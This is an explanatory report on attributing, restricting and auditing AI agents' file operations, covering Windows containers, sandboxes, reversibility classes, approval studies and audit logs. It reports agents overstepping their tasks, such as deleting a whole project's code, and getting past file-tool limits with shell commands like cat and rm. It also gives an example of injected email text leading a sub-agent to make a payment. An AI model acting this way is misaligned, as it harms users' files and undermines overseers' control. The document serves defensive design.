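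One of Microsoft's stated goals was to let people distinguish all of an agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft also wrote, as a design principle, that Windows "should be able to" verify those actions with a log that reveals tampering, but this was not a finished feature. On some company computers, the preview failed to delete the profiles created for agent accounts after the agent had finished.

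Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) followed as an early preview in June 2026. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and MXC runs the agent in a container that enforces the list. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026) dates the general release to 7 October. MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in the identity presented to Windows.

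A session container has a separate user account, which can be local to the computer or come from Entra. Microsoft states that Windows attributes all activity in the container to this account. A file deletion should therefore appear in the Windows log under the agent's account, but that entry alone would not show that Ana had started the session. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* adds that these containers have their own desktop and clipboard and exist only on Windows.

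A process container is lighter and stays within the user's environment. IlSoftware.it reports that these containers use mechanisms based on AppContainer, an older Windows sandbox. A process in an AppContainer has the user's identity and an extra identifier for the container, and Windows checks both when the process tries to open a file. The standard file entry, number 4663, has a field for the account but none for the container. Judging by that format, a deletion from a process container would still appear under "ana".

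This limitation affects coding agents, which were involved in all four of the cases compared earlier. Microsoft recommends process containers for these agents because the containers respond quickly, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot uses them.

Microsoft has promised a remedy but published little detail. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* states that for a coding agent in the user's session, "processes and tokens can be tagged for attribution". It does not explain what the tag contains, which software sets it or whether it reaches the file log. On 25 November 2026, the page still used the future tense for Entra's role in separating agent actions from human ones. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement, had promised this "soon", and Exame listed it among the features left for later. Yet on 17 November Microsoft wrote, in the present tense, that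 identity controls for local agents let security teams restrict an agent without restricting the employee. Some customers may have had a preview.

An administrator can settle the question for a particular computer by turning on auditing for a test folder, having the agent delete a file there from a process container, and looking at the resulting entry. MXC's activity reports are not a substitute because, according to Clubic, they help developers adjust the rules by recording operations outside the agent's permissions. A deletion within those permissions would not appear in them.

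| Feature | Earlier stage | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Session containers, with a distinct account | Preview in June, requiring a test version of Windows | Generally available since October |
| Process containers, in the user's environment | Preview in June | Generally available since October |
| Containers based on small virtual machines | Planned in June | Experimental when MXC was released in October |
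| Entra's separation of agent and user activity in the user's session | Promised "soon" in October | Still in the future tense on Microsoft's developer page |
| Intune policies for containers | Promised "soon" in October | Rolling out for supported agents |
| Intune's blocking of computers with forbidden agents | New in November | Public preview |

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported the October promise about Intune, and Microsoft described the policies as rolling out on 17 November. Support also varies by agent. Exame reported in October that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already worked with MXC, while Anthropic's support was planned.

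### Linux, macOS and cloud identities

MXC also runs on Linux and macOS, but without session containers. IlSoftware.it reports that MXC's process containers use Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Both tools restrict what a program can reach, but neither by itself gives the program a separate account outside the sandbox. An organisation that wants such an account has to create it by older methods. The systemd service manager can start an agent under a named account on Linux, and launchd can do the same on macOS.

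The Linux audit system can record both the ID with which a person logged in and the ID under which a program is running. If Ana logs in and uses the sudo command to start the agent under the account "agent-tidy", the login ID normally remains hers while the user ID becomes the agent's. A single entry then identifies both the person and the agent, much like a delegated token. This doesn't work for an agent that the system starts in the background, because nobody has logged in.

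Cloud services have no local user ID to inherit, so they depend on identities in a directory. Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own entry in the directory that lists a company's employees. Microsoft is extending it to agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Databricks, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and is due to finish the rollout in December 2026. Once an administrator connects a platform, its agents receive an identity automatically. The administrator can apply access rules to an agent or revoke its access. This extension was a preview, and Microsoft warns that its capabilities vary by platform.

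An agent's Entra identity appears only in the records of systems where the agent signs in with it. If the agent signs in to a file service with an old shared password, the service will record the shared account instead.

Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres that is separate from the user's. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* explains that many older programs have no interface for other software, so an agent has to operate them through the screen as a person would. The agent has its own identity, which administrators can restrict more tightly than an employee's. Changes are easier to attribute than if the agent shared Ana's laptop, because her own programs don't run on the same machine.

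### Should an agent have rights of its own?

An agent can have its own name and still use only its user's permissions, as with the delegated token. People disagree about whether it should also have its own permissions.

The argument for having an agent borrow its user's rights is that the agent should not become a way around access control. If an agent can open the payroll files and takes requests from anyone, an employee who is barred from payroll can ask it for the figures. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, Microsoft adopted a rule for Windows that an agent must never have more privileges than the user who started it. Booth and colleagues raise a subtler version, in which an agent combines data from several sources and nobody has decided whether the user may see the combined result. Borrowed rights are also easier to withdraw, because they end when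 the employee leaves.

An agent that runs under an employee's account has all the access she needs for her job, though its task may need only one folder. Some agents, such as one that sorts invoices every night or answers questions for a whole department, have no obvious user whose account they could use. Running such an agent under an employee's account makes her responsible for actions she knows nothing about, and the agent may stop working when she resigns.

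Much of the disagreement disappears once agents that work for a particular person are separated from agents that run without a user. When an agent works for a particular person, the file service can allow only what both of them may do. Ana's agent would have permission to delete files in the drafts folder but not in payroll, and if Ana lost her access to the drafts, the agent would lose it too. A delegated token contains both names, but the service has to be set up to check both. This check would not have saved Ana's 340 files, because both she and the agent needed the right to delete drafts. An agent that runs without a user needs its own rights, kept as narrow as possible, and a named person who is responsible for it.

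### NIST's open questions

Standards bodies have not settled these questions. In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to give an agent minimal rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

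SPIFFE already covers much of the work of issuing and renewing keys, and token exchange provides a format for acting on someone's behalf. The paper's question about how an agent might convey the intent of its actions is much harder, because a model can produce a plausible reason for any deletion, and a signature on that reason would prove only where it came from.

The proposed project would also be limited to agents inside an enterprise. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help much with an unfamiliar one that reaches a shared folder.

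Comments closed on 2 April 2026. NIST had said it would use them to decide whether to go ahead, and that the next steps could include a project description and a call for collaborators. It intended to produce a practice guide, with a working example built in its laboratories from commercial products. No such guide is known as of December 2026. Meanwhile, companies are registering agents with whatever their suppliers offer. If NIST later recommends different identifying information, those companies will have to add it to agents already in use.

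## Limiting what an agent may read, move or delete

Giving an agent its own account puts its name in the records, but the agent can still delete 340 files if that account has the right to delete them. Access control is meant to prevent this by limiting what each user or program may do. Engineers designed it for people and for programs with fixed behaviour, and it has gaps when an agent chooses its actions as it works.

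*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no known victim. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and checked its output. Like the collections of incidents described earlier, the reports can't show how often agents do harm, but they are good evidence of how existing limits fail.

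### Rights follow the account, not the task

Ana's agent needs only one folder of drafts, but the operating system grants rights by account and has no record of the agent's task. Giving the agent a separate account limits its access only as far as an administrator has narrowed that account's rights, and those rights may not suit the agent's next task.

In 50 of the 290 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent was asked to find a file in a project and searched the user's whole home folder. Another was supposed to delete only files it had created but deleted all the project's code. Of the reports of actual harm or a working attack, 42% involved files outside the project. Agents often have good reasons to go outside the project, since many programs keep their settings in the home folder. Confining an agent to one folder can therefore stop it from finishing its work.

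### Acting for the wrong person

In the confused deputy problem, which is older than AI agents, someone gets around the limits on their own rights by using a program that has more. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example, in which a compiler had the right to write usage statistics in a protected folder. A user without that right told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in the same folder. The compiler opened the file with its own rights and overwrote the bills.

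The person whose request an agent carries out may have no account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task was only to read. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service receives the calling agent's identity, but no information that a stranger's email caused the call.

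Giving the sub-agent a read-only token would help prevent this, because the original task required only reading. Checking that both the user and the agent have the necessary permission would not prevent it, because both may be allowed to make payments.

### Writing, deleting and moving

Many systems combine the right to edit with the right to delete. On Linux, deleting a file normally requires write permission on its folder, not on the file itself. If Ana's agent is allowed to add a summary to the shared folder, it can usually delete everything else there. Windows has separate rights for writing and deleting, but its commonly used "Modify" permission includes both.

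An agent without permission to delete files can still destroy their contents, for example by replacing a 40-page report with an empty file of the same name. Of the harmful operations Zhong and colleagues examined, 44% were writes, 39% were deletions and the rest were leaks of secrets. Some agents had replaced source code with placeholders or real content with generated data.

Moving a file can also involve deleting it. A move within one disk normally changes only the file's name or location, but in a move between disks, the program copies the file and then deletes the original. If the agent isn't allowed to delete files, the original stays behind, and people may end up editing different copies. A move can also destroy a different file. On Linux, moving "notes.docx" into an archive folder that already contains a "notes.docx" can replace the existing file without a delete command.

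### Links and shells get around limits

The 48,218 files were lost when a clean-up script followed links out of a test copy and into the live project. Checking the text of a path does not prevent this, because "drafts/old/plan.docx" begins with the name of a permitted folder even if "old" is a link to payroll. The software has to find out where the link leads before it decides whether to allow the deletion, and another program could still change the link between the check and the deletion. It is safer for the operating system to enforce the limit when the program opens or deletes the file.

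A limit on the agent's file tool leaves a larger gap because it does not cover shell commands. The harness carries out the file tool's operations itself, so it can check each path, but a shell command runs as a separate program. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents got past a restriction by using shell commands. Agents that could not read a file with the file tool printed it with `cat`, and agents that could not delete one used `rm`.

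Harnesses try to restrict agents' commands by comparing them with lists of forbidden or permitted patterns. Such filters failed in 52 reports. A filter against deletion must recognise "rm", "unlink", "find -delete", Python's "os.remove" and any script that does the same thing. Even a routine-looking build command may run a script that deletes files.

This table lists the limits that Zhong and colleagues found in six coding agents, any of which may have changed since. OpenCode is an open-source agent. "Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it outside the sandbox.

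| Agent | File tool inside the project | File tool outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writes | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |

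### Harmless reads that add up

Suppose one file lists Ana's colleagues with their pay grades and another lists the salary for each grade. Everyone in her department may open both. An agent that combines them into a new shared spreadsheet has published each person's salary, though nobody authorized it to. File permissions don't prevent this, because the system checks each read separately.

A harness can partly limit the spread of information from files an agent reads by tracking what a run has read and restricting what the run may send or write afterwards. These restrictions also block some harmless work, since most useful reports combine several files.

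### Narrow mounts, read-only folders and sandboxes

The simplest way to protect a file is to leave it out of the agent's view. A mount makes a folder available at a particular place in the file system, and a sandbox can give a program its own set of mounts. On Linux, a harness could use Bubblewrap to run each shell command like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --tmpfs /home --tmpfs /srv --tmpfs /run --tmpfs /tmp \
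      --bind /srv/team/drafts /srv/team/drafts \
      --unshare-net --die-with-parent \
      sh -c "$COMMAND"
```

The first line makes the whole disk read-only. The second hides four folders behind empty temporary ones, and the third makes the drafts folder visible again and writable. The fourth cuts off the network and stops the command if the harness stops. A deletion outside the drafts folder fails whether the command uses "rm" or Python, because the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the limit. A link from the drafts folder to payroll won't work if payroll is also under "/srv". The command can still delete everything inside the drafts folder.

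Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox was either too strict, blocking tests or builds, or too loose to protect files inside it. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox push users to turn it off. Adding a folder later is also awkward. When a program starts, Docker and Bubblewrap fix which folders it can access. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, lets a running process add restrictions but never remove them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

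Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that can pause an agent when it tries to open a path that no rule covers. YoloFS then shows the user the path, such as a private key in the home folder, and the user's answer can become a rule for the rest of the run. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer answers from the user with it. YoloFS is research software for Linux, and its developers ran the evaluation.

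Many tasks, such as searching, comparing and summarising files, require only read access to those files, and the agent can save its results elsewhere. For a clean-up, Ana's agent could start with read-only access, list the files it proposes to delete and receive more rights only after she accepts the list. This adds a step and does not prevent leaks, because an agent that reads a password can still disclose it.

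An administrator can also let an agent edit files without letting it delete them. On Windows, the administrator must withhold both the "Delete" right on the file and the "Delete subfolders and files" right on its folder, since either is enough to delete the file. On Linux, the sticky bit setting on a shared folder prevents accounts from deleting or renaming files that belong to others, unless they own the folder. But many programs save a document by writing a new file and replacing the old one, so withholding deletion can break ordinary saving. This restriction therefore suits agents that only add files better than those that edit existing ones.

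### Rights that end with the task

An agent that needs to delete files for ten minutes should lose that right afterwards. A short-lived token only partly achieves this, because it expires at a set time and the task may end sooner. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of a sub-agent that still has a working token after the user has cancelled the task.

Withdrawing permission may not stop work already in progress. Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a process can keep writing to a file it already has open. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that changing permissions during a task must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start is not enough. It also warns of sub-agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. The harness should therefore end a task by cancelling its tokens, stopping every process in the run and removing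 the sandbox.

Somebody also has to decide when the task is over. If the agent's access expires too soon, a reorganisation can stop after 200 of 400 moves, leaving the folder half reorganised. A harness can reduce this risk by requesting an extension between moves and listing the finished moves if the extension is refused.

### Windows: one consent for six folders

Microsoft's preview of separate agent accounts shows how coarse such limits can be in practice. Since the preview builds of December 2025, an agent has needed consent to use six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft lists three settings for each agent:

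- "Allow Always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user when the agent needs them.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

The news site Windows Latest pointed out that each setting covers all six folders. Ana can give one agent more access than another, but she can't let an agent sort her photographs without also opening her documents to it. She also can't allow reading without writing. When Windows Latest examined the feature, the pop-up offered "Not now", and "Never allow" was available only on the agent's settings page.

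The settings also don't cover some folders. An agent's account can use any folder that is open to "Authenticated Users", a Windows group that includes nearly every account that signs in. Windows normally lets this group modify files in new folders created directly on the C: drive. If Ana keeps the shared files in "C:\Team", an agent may be able to change them even after she has selected "Never allow". An administrator can check for this group in the folder's security properties and remove it, but anyone who relied on the group for access will then need their own permission.

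On the same support page, Microsoft says that in principle an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permission for six folders at once, with no expiry date for "Allow Always", falls well short of that. The page records no revision after 5 December 2025, and no later version with a choice for each folder is known. The containers that Microsoft released in October 2026 can restrict an agent to particular files, but the agent's developer specifies those files, so Ana still can't choose which folders to allow.

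### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Ana's agent needs to delete drafts to do its job, so even narrow limits have to allow some deletions. One way to decide which actions should wait for her is to consider what would happen if they were mistakes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) sets out five Reversibility Classes. The examples come from the paper's list of tools.

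| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Showing changes prepared in Git | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Making a Git commit, which saves a version of a project | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
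| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes prepared for a Git commit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Changing database rows | Never act alone; a person may authorise it |

R1 has three conditions. A full copy of the earlier state must exist, the principal must already have the right to restore it without anyone's help, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the changed version. An audit log that contains the old text would satisfy only the first condition.

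A class describes a tool call in a particular setting, so the same action can move between classes. Deleting Ana's draft is R4 if no copy exists. An organisation can lower the deletion to R1 if its own software first saves a copy and confirms it, but if saving fails, the deletion returns to R4. The classifier checks that the confirmation exists but doesn't make the copy. Sending a file to an outsider is R4 whether or not copies exist, and so is any call to a tool the classifier doesn't recognise. In the tested software, calls in R2, R3 and R4 triggered a request for approval, while R0 and R1 calls remained subject to the agent's ordinary permission rules.

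*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presented an earlier scheme with four classes. It treated a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi disagree about email to outsiders, since deleting or correcting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Their stricter rule is the better default for an agent with access to confidential files.

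### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from an AI system. They placed 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. They then compared the classes with the hints that MCP tools can include about themselves, such as whether a tool only reads or may destroy data. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 (24.5%) had hints that did not match their draft class. In 20 cases the hints would have let a tool run without approval when the draft class required it, and in 41 cases the hints would have required approval when the draft class did not. The hints also cannot express R2.

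These differences don't show which side was right. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. For most of them, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft class, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The drafts put 65 of the 150 tools in classes that need no approval, but Sufi's ratings put only 31 there. So even people who know the scheme well can reach very different results with it. Nobody independent rated the tools, so the matches don't show that half the draft ratings were correct. An organisation should check the class of each tool it uses, especially those in R0 and R1.

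The authors also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where a gate based on the classes would have required approval. The runs came from two sets of benchmark tasks and used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 47 runs, a planted attack achieved its goal. The authors could tie 29 of these attacks to a particular action, and the gate would have required approval in all 29 cases. A simpler rule requiring approval before writes would have done so in 18.

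All 11 extra cases depend on how the test modelled web reads. The address used to fetch a page can contain data that the agent has just read, so the gate treated fetching as a possible leak. With fetching treated as an ordinary read, the gate also caught only 18. The result supports watching for leaks through web requests but gives little evidence about the classes in general. It is also unknown how a person would have answered at any of the 29 stops.

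The gate also did not reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Separate experiments in the paper tested whether files, Git projects and databases could be restored.

### POLAR's graded score

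*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 instead of assigning it to one of five classes. It searches for a series of steps that would reverse the action. A person specifies beforehand which tools reverse which others and gives each pair a confidence weight. An exact reversal keeps its full weight, and a partial one loses some of it for whatever cannot be recovered. An effect that is outside the system or cannot be reversed scores 0.

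Suppose cancelling a booking has a weight of 0.95, but the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.2. That step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76. The whole series of steps gets the score of its weakest step, so other steps scoring 1.0 would not raise it. POLAR's tested version refuses anything below 0.80, so it would refuse this booking. Other versions ask the user or just record the score.

The 979 plans that POLAR approved in one set of runs had only four different scores, so its graded score may not be more precise than five classes. Both methods depend on somebody's description of what can be reversed. The classes are easier to explain to a person who has to approve an action. POLAR has the advantage of naming the recovery steps, which a person can inspect, but it doesn't run them to check that they work.

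Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three industries. Task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models did better at airline tasks, but most did worse in retail, probably because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers had requested. In one airline test, a version that refused nearly every change gained slightly more than full POLAR, 0.087 points against 0.080, so much of the benefit may have come from refusing more often. The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

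### How carefully people review requests

A request for approval protects files only if someone reads it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended partly on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

Experiments can measure how often people miss a dangerous request, which such accounts can't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, a permission request displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had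 less reason to be careful than Ana would with her own files. That explains the decline over a session less well, because the files weren't theirs at the start either.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This alone is weak evidence that they approved without checking, because most requests are probably harmless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of these rejections must have been about quality rather than safety, but people still seem to engage more with one plan than with a long series of commands.

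An independent experiment found better results with simpler requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an imaginary assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the requests described each action in everyday language, there were only 18 of them, and the unwanted actions included a harmless phone call to an airport.

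Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when asked. For example, 17 of the 29 people in this group who were asked about permanently deleting an old work timesheet agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 who had to decide on every action individually. Yan had added some people to the rules group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

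People may also fail to understand what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, often because users were tired of answering requests.

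### Letting software do the reviewing

Anthropic responded to these problems with a second model that checks commands. In the experiment, this classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to its default settings, so independent tests would be more convincing.

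In Anthropic's earlier figures, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A clean-up request such as "clear out the old drafts" could lead to the same mistake. Auto mode also lets the agent's file tool edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because programmers can review those edits in Git. An ordinary shared folder has no such history, so the exception is less safe there. Anthropic does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

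Another approach is to check a command's effects before accepting them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that saves a container's state, runs the command inside the container and records what it does. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the saved state. In one test, it blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that used the same commands as dangerous ones. Restoring the container cannot take back data that has already left it, so a trial run needs tight control of the network.

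### Which actions should wait

Ana will review requests better if she gets few of them, so reading the drafts folder and adding new files there should not need her approval. Nor should edits and moves, provided that the harness has confirmed a saved copy, recorded the original location and will not replace another file. The harness should pause the agent before it does any of the following:

- deletes or overwrites a file without a confirmed copy
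- deletes backups, earlier versions or the contents of a recycle bin
- changes who may open a file
- sends a file or its contents to someone outside the organisation
- works outside the folder named in the task

In a clean-up, the agent should get approval before deleting many files, even if copies are saved, because restoring 340 files takes time and colleagues may notice they are missing first. Ana should get one request for the whole batch, listing the files, when each was last edited, the rule the agent used to choose them, and how long she would have to undo the deletion. If her agent had taken "old drafts" to mean any file with "draft" in the name, she would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake in that list. After she approves, the harness should let the agent delete only the listed files and require a new request for any others.

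Salerno and colleagues suggest two further rules for permission systems. Repeated approval should not automatically become a standing permission, since the user may simply be tired of answering. Users should also be able to reject an approach as a whole. Otherwise, if Ana refuses to let the agent delete a file with one command, it may respond by trying a different command.

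## Recording what agents do to files

Limits and approvals restrict what an agent can damage, but the administrator at Ana's company still needs a record of what the agent did within them. Three kinds of software can keep this record: the operating system of the computer the agent runs on, the agent's harness, and the service that stores the files.

Suppose one of Ana's sub-agents moved the 60 files individually with the harness's file tool, while the other wrote a script, clean.py, and ran it to delete the 340. The harness would record 60 moves, but its only entry for the deletions would be the command "python3 clean.py". The operating system could record all 340 deletions, but not Ana's request to clear out the old drafts.

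### Linux audit rules

A program asks the Linux kernel to open, rename or delete a file by making a system call. The kernel's audit system can write an entry for each such call, but for files it does so only where an administrator has set a rule. This rule covers changes to the drafts folder:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/team/drafts -F perm=wa -F key=team-drafts
```

The "dir" field covers the folder and everything beneath it. "perm=wa" selects system calls that write (including deletions and renames) or change attributes such as permissions. The key is a label that an investigator can search for later. Programs built for 32-bit systems need a second rule with "arch=b32". *audit.rules(7)*, a Linux manual page, warns that a rule for a folder does not cover other disks or shares mounted inside that folder. Programs can also submit file operations in batches through a newer interface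 called io_uring, which needs separate rules.

The entry for a deletion contains the time, the file's path, the program, its process ID and its parent's process ID. It also contains the user ID and the login identifier, which Red Hat's *Audit System Reference* lists as "auid". The login identifier stays Ana's even when she starts the agent under another account, and an ordinary program can't change it. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that loads the rules, an administrator can also make it permanent once set, though this causes problems in some containers.

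The login identifier can point to the wrong person when one agent serves several people. A user of the linux-audit mailing list had logged in, switched accounts and started an application that handled files for his colleagues. The log recorded everyone's actions under his identifier. Similarly, if an administrator started a shared agent from her own login, the log would attribute deletions that Ana requested to the administrator. The reply on the list recommended having the system start such programs. The login identifier is then unset, which the log displays as 4294967295, so the harness has to supply the name of the person who made the request.

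Even a correct entry contains only part of what happened. The rule above records that a program opened a file for writing, but not each write, because according to *auditctl(8)* these "would overwhelm the logs". It doesn't record the old or new text either. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent records, says that the audit system also cannot link a series of system calls to the agent action that caused them.

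Audit rules also slow the computer down, since the kernel checks them at every system call any program makes. If entries arrive faster than the logging program can save them, the kernel may discard some. It counts the discarded entries, and an investigator should check that count before concluding that an agent left a file alone.

### Notices from fanotify

Linux has another interface, fanotify, which notifies programs such as virus scanners about file activity. It can cover a whole file system and report when a process creates, modifies, renames or deletes a file. The basic notice includes the process ID but not the user account or the time, so the receiving program must add both. A short-lived process may end before the program can look up which account it ran under.

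*fanotify(7)* lists several other gaps. The kernel may merge consecutive events from the same process on the same file. It also drops events when the queue is full, though it reports that it has done so. fanotify does not report edits made through memory mapping, in which a program changes a file as if it were part of memory, or changes that other computers make on a network share.

These gaps make fanotify a poor audit log, but unlike the audit system, it can pause a program's attempt to open a file until another program responds. This leaves time to examine the file before an agent changes it. The manual page lists no such pause before a deletion.

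### Windows and macOS

To log file access on Windows, an administrator must change two settings. The first turns on the audit category described in Microsoft's *Audit File System*. The second is each folder's system access control list, which specifies the accounts and kinds of access to record. The default lists produce no entries. Microsoft advises against turning the category on without a plan for using the results, because badly chosen lists fill the log with useless entries.

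On Windows, an investigator needs two log entries to establish that a file was deleted. Entry 4663 includes the file's path and the access right that the program used, but Microsoft notes that the delete right also appears there when a program renames a file. Entry 4660 appears only after a real deletion, but it identifies the file by a handle ID, a temporary number for the open file, instead of by name. The investigator can match the two entries by handle ID and process ID if they are close together in time, since Windows reuses both numbers. In Ana's folder, each of the 340 deletions should produce such a pair, while a move within the same disk should produce a 4663 without a 4660.

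To trace the process to the harness, the investigator also needs Microsoft's entry 4688, which records the start of a process. Windows leaves the command line out of this entry unless an administrator changes another setting. Without the command line, the entry shows that Python started but not that it ran clean.py.

Apple's equivalent for macOS is Endpoint Security, an interface for security software. It reports when a process starts, opens a file, renames it, deletes it or closes it after a change, and identifies the process, its parent and its account. The security software can also allow or refuse some actions before they happen. Messages are numbered in sequence, so a gap shows that some are missing. Endpoint Security keeps no log, so a company must install a program that saves the messages. That program needs access to the whole disk and Apple's permission to use the interface. Administrators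 can view the messages with Apple's `eslogger` command, though it suits testing better than permanent logging.

### The harness's own log

Many companies already have harness records of requests and tool calls without having planned for them. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) examined the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on users' computers. The session files, stored in the user's home folder, can contain requests, commands, file paths and the times of recent activity.

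*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends logging incoming messages, tool calls, permission checks, uses of credentials, changes to the agent's memory, and network requests. It observes that most agents write only a simple text log, which a malicious tool can overwrite. This is hard to prevent while the log is kept on the same computer and under the same account as the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the audited program writes its own audit log, in files that its tools can modify.

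The harness should record each approval as a separate entry, with the person's name, the time and the exact text the person saw. If Ana approved "python3 clean.py" without seeing a list of files, the record should not list her as having approved 340 deletions. The harness should also save the script, or at least a hash of it, since an agent may write a script, run it and delete it within a minute.

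It is better for a harness to write one entry before each tool call and another after it, because a harness that writes only when a call finishes will have no entry for a call that crashed the computer halfway through. AgentFS, a file system for agents from the database company Turso, has a "pending" status for unfinished calls. According to Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes*, AgentFS keeps each call's tool, parameters, result and times in the same database as the agent's files, and a separate command lists the files that the session created, modified or deleted. Ana's administrator would therefore find both the agent's command and a list of the missing files. But the sample entry for a tool call doesn't list the files the call changed, so after a session with many calls he would still have to work out which call deleted which files.

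Recording tool calls takes little computing time, but the log ends up containing whatever the agent has read, including confidential text and sometimes passwords.

### Logs from the storage service

If the shared folder is in the cloud, the storage service can record every change, including those from computers the company does not manage. An agent can't avoid this log by using a shell command instead of the harness's file tool. How much the log contains depends on the service and its settings.

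| Service | File events without further setup | What to check or turn on | Nearest thing to an agent field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (SharePoint and OneDrive) | Reads, edits, moves and deletions, if auditing is on, as it normally is | That nobody has turned auditing off | User and client application |
| Google Drive | Views, edits, moves and deletions, on editions that include Drive logs | The company's edition and each user's licence | User and, for some requests, the application |
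| Amazon S3 | Changes to buckets (the top-level containers), but not to the files in them | "Data events" in CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, at extra cost | Role and session name |

The S3 default is the most dangerous of these because an administrator who turns on data events after a loss will have no CloudTrail record of the loss.

The usual file entries in these services have no field for an agent's run or the instruction behind it. If the agent uses Ana's login, the only sign of it may be an application's name beside hers. On S3, a harness can identify the run by requesting temporary credentials for each one and using the run's identifier as the session name, which CloudTrail then includes in every entry. Vendors often change their formats, so the test deletion suggested earlier for Windows containers is worth doing here too.

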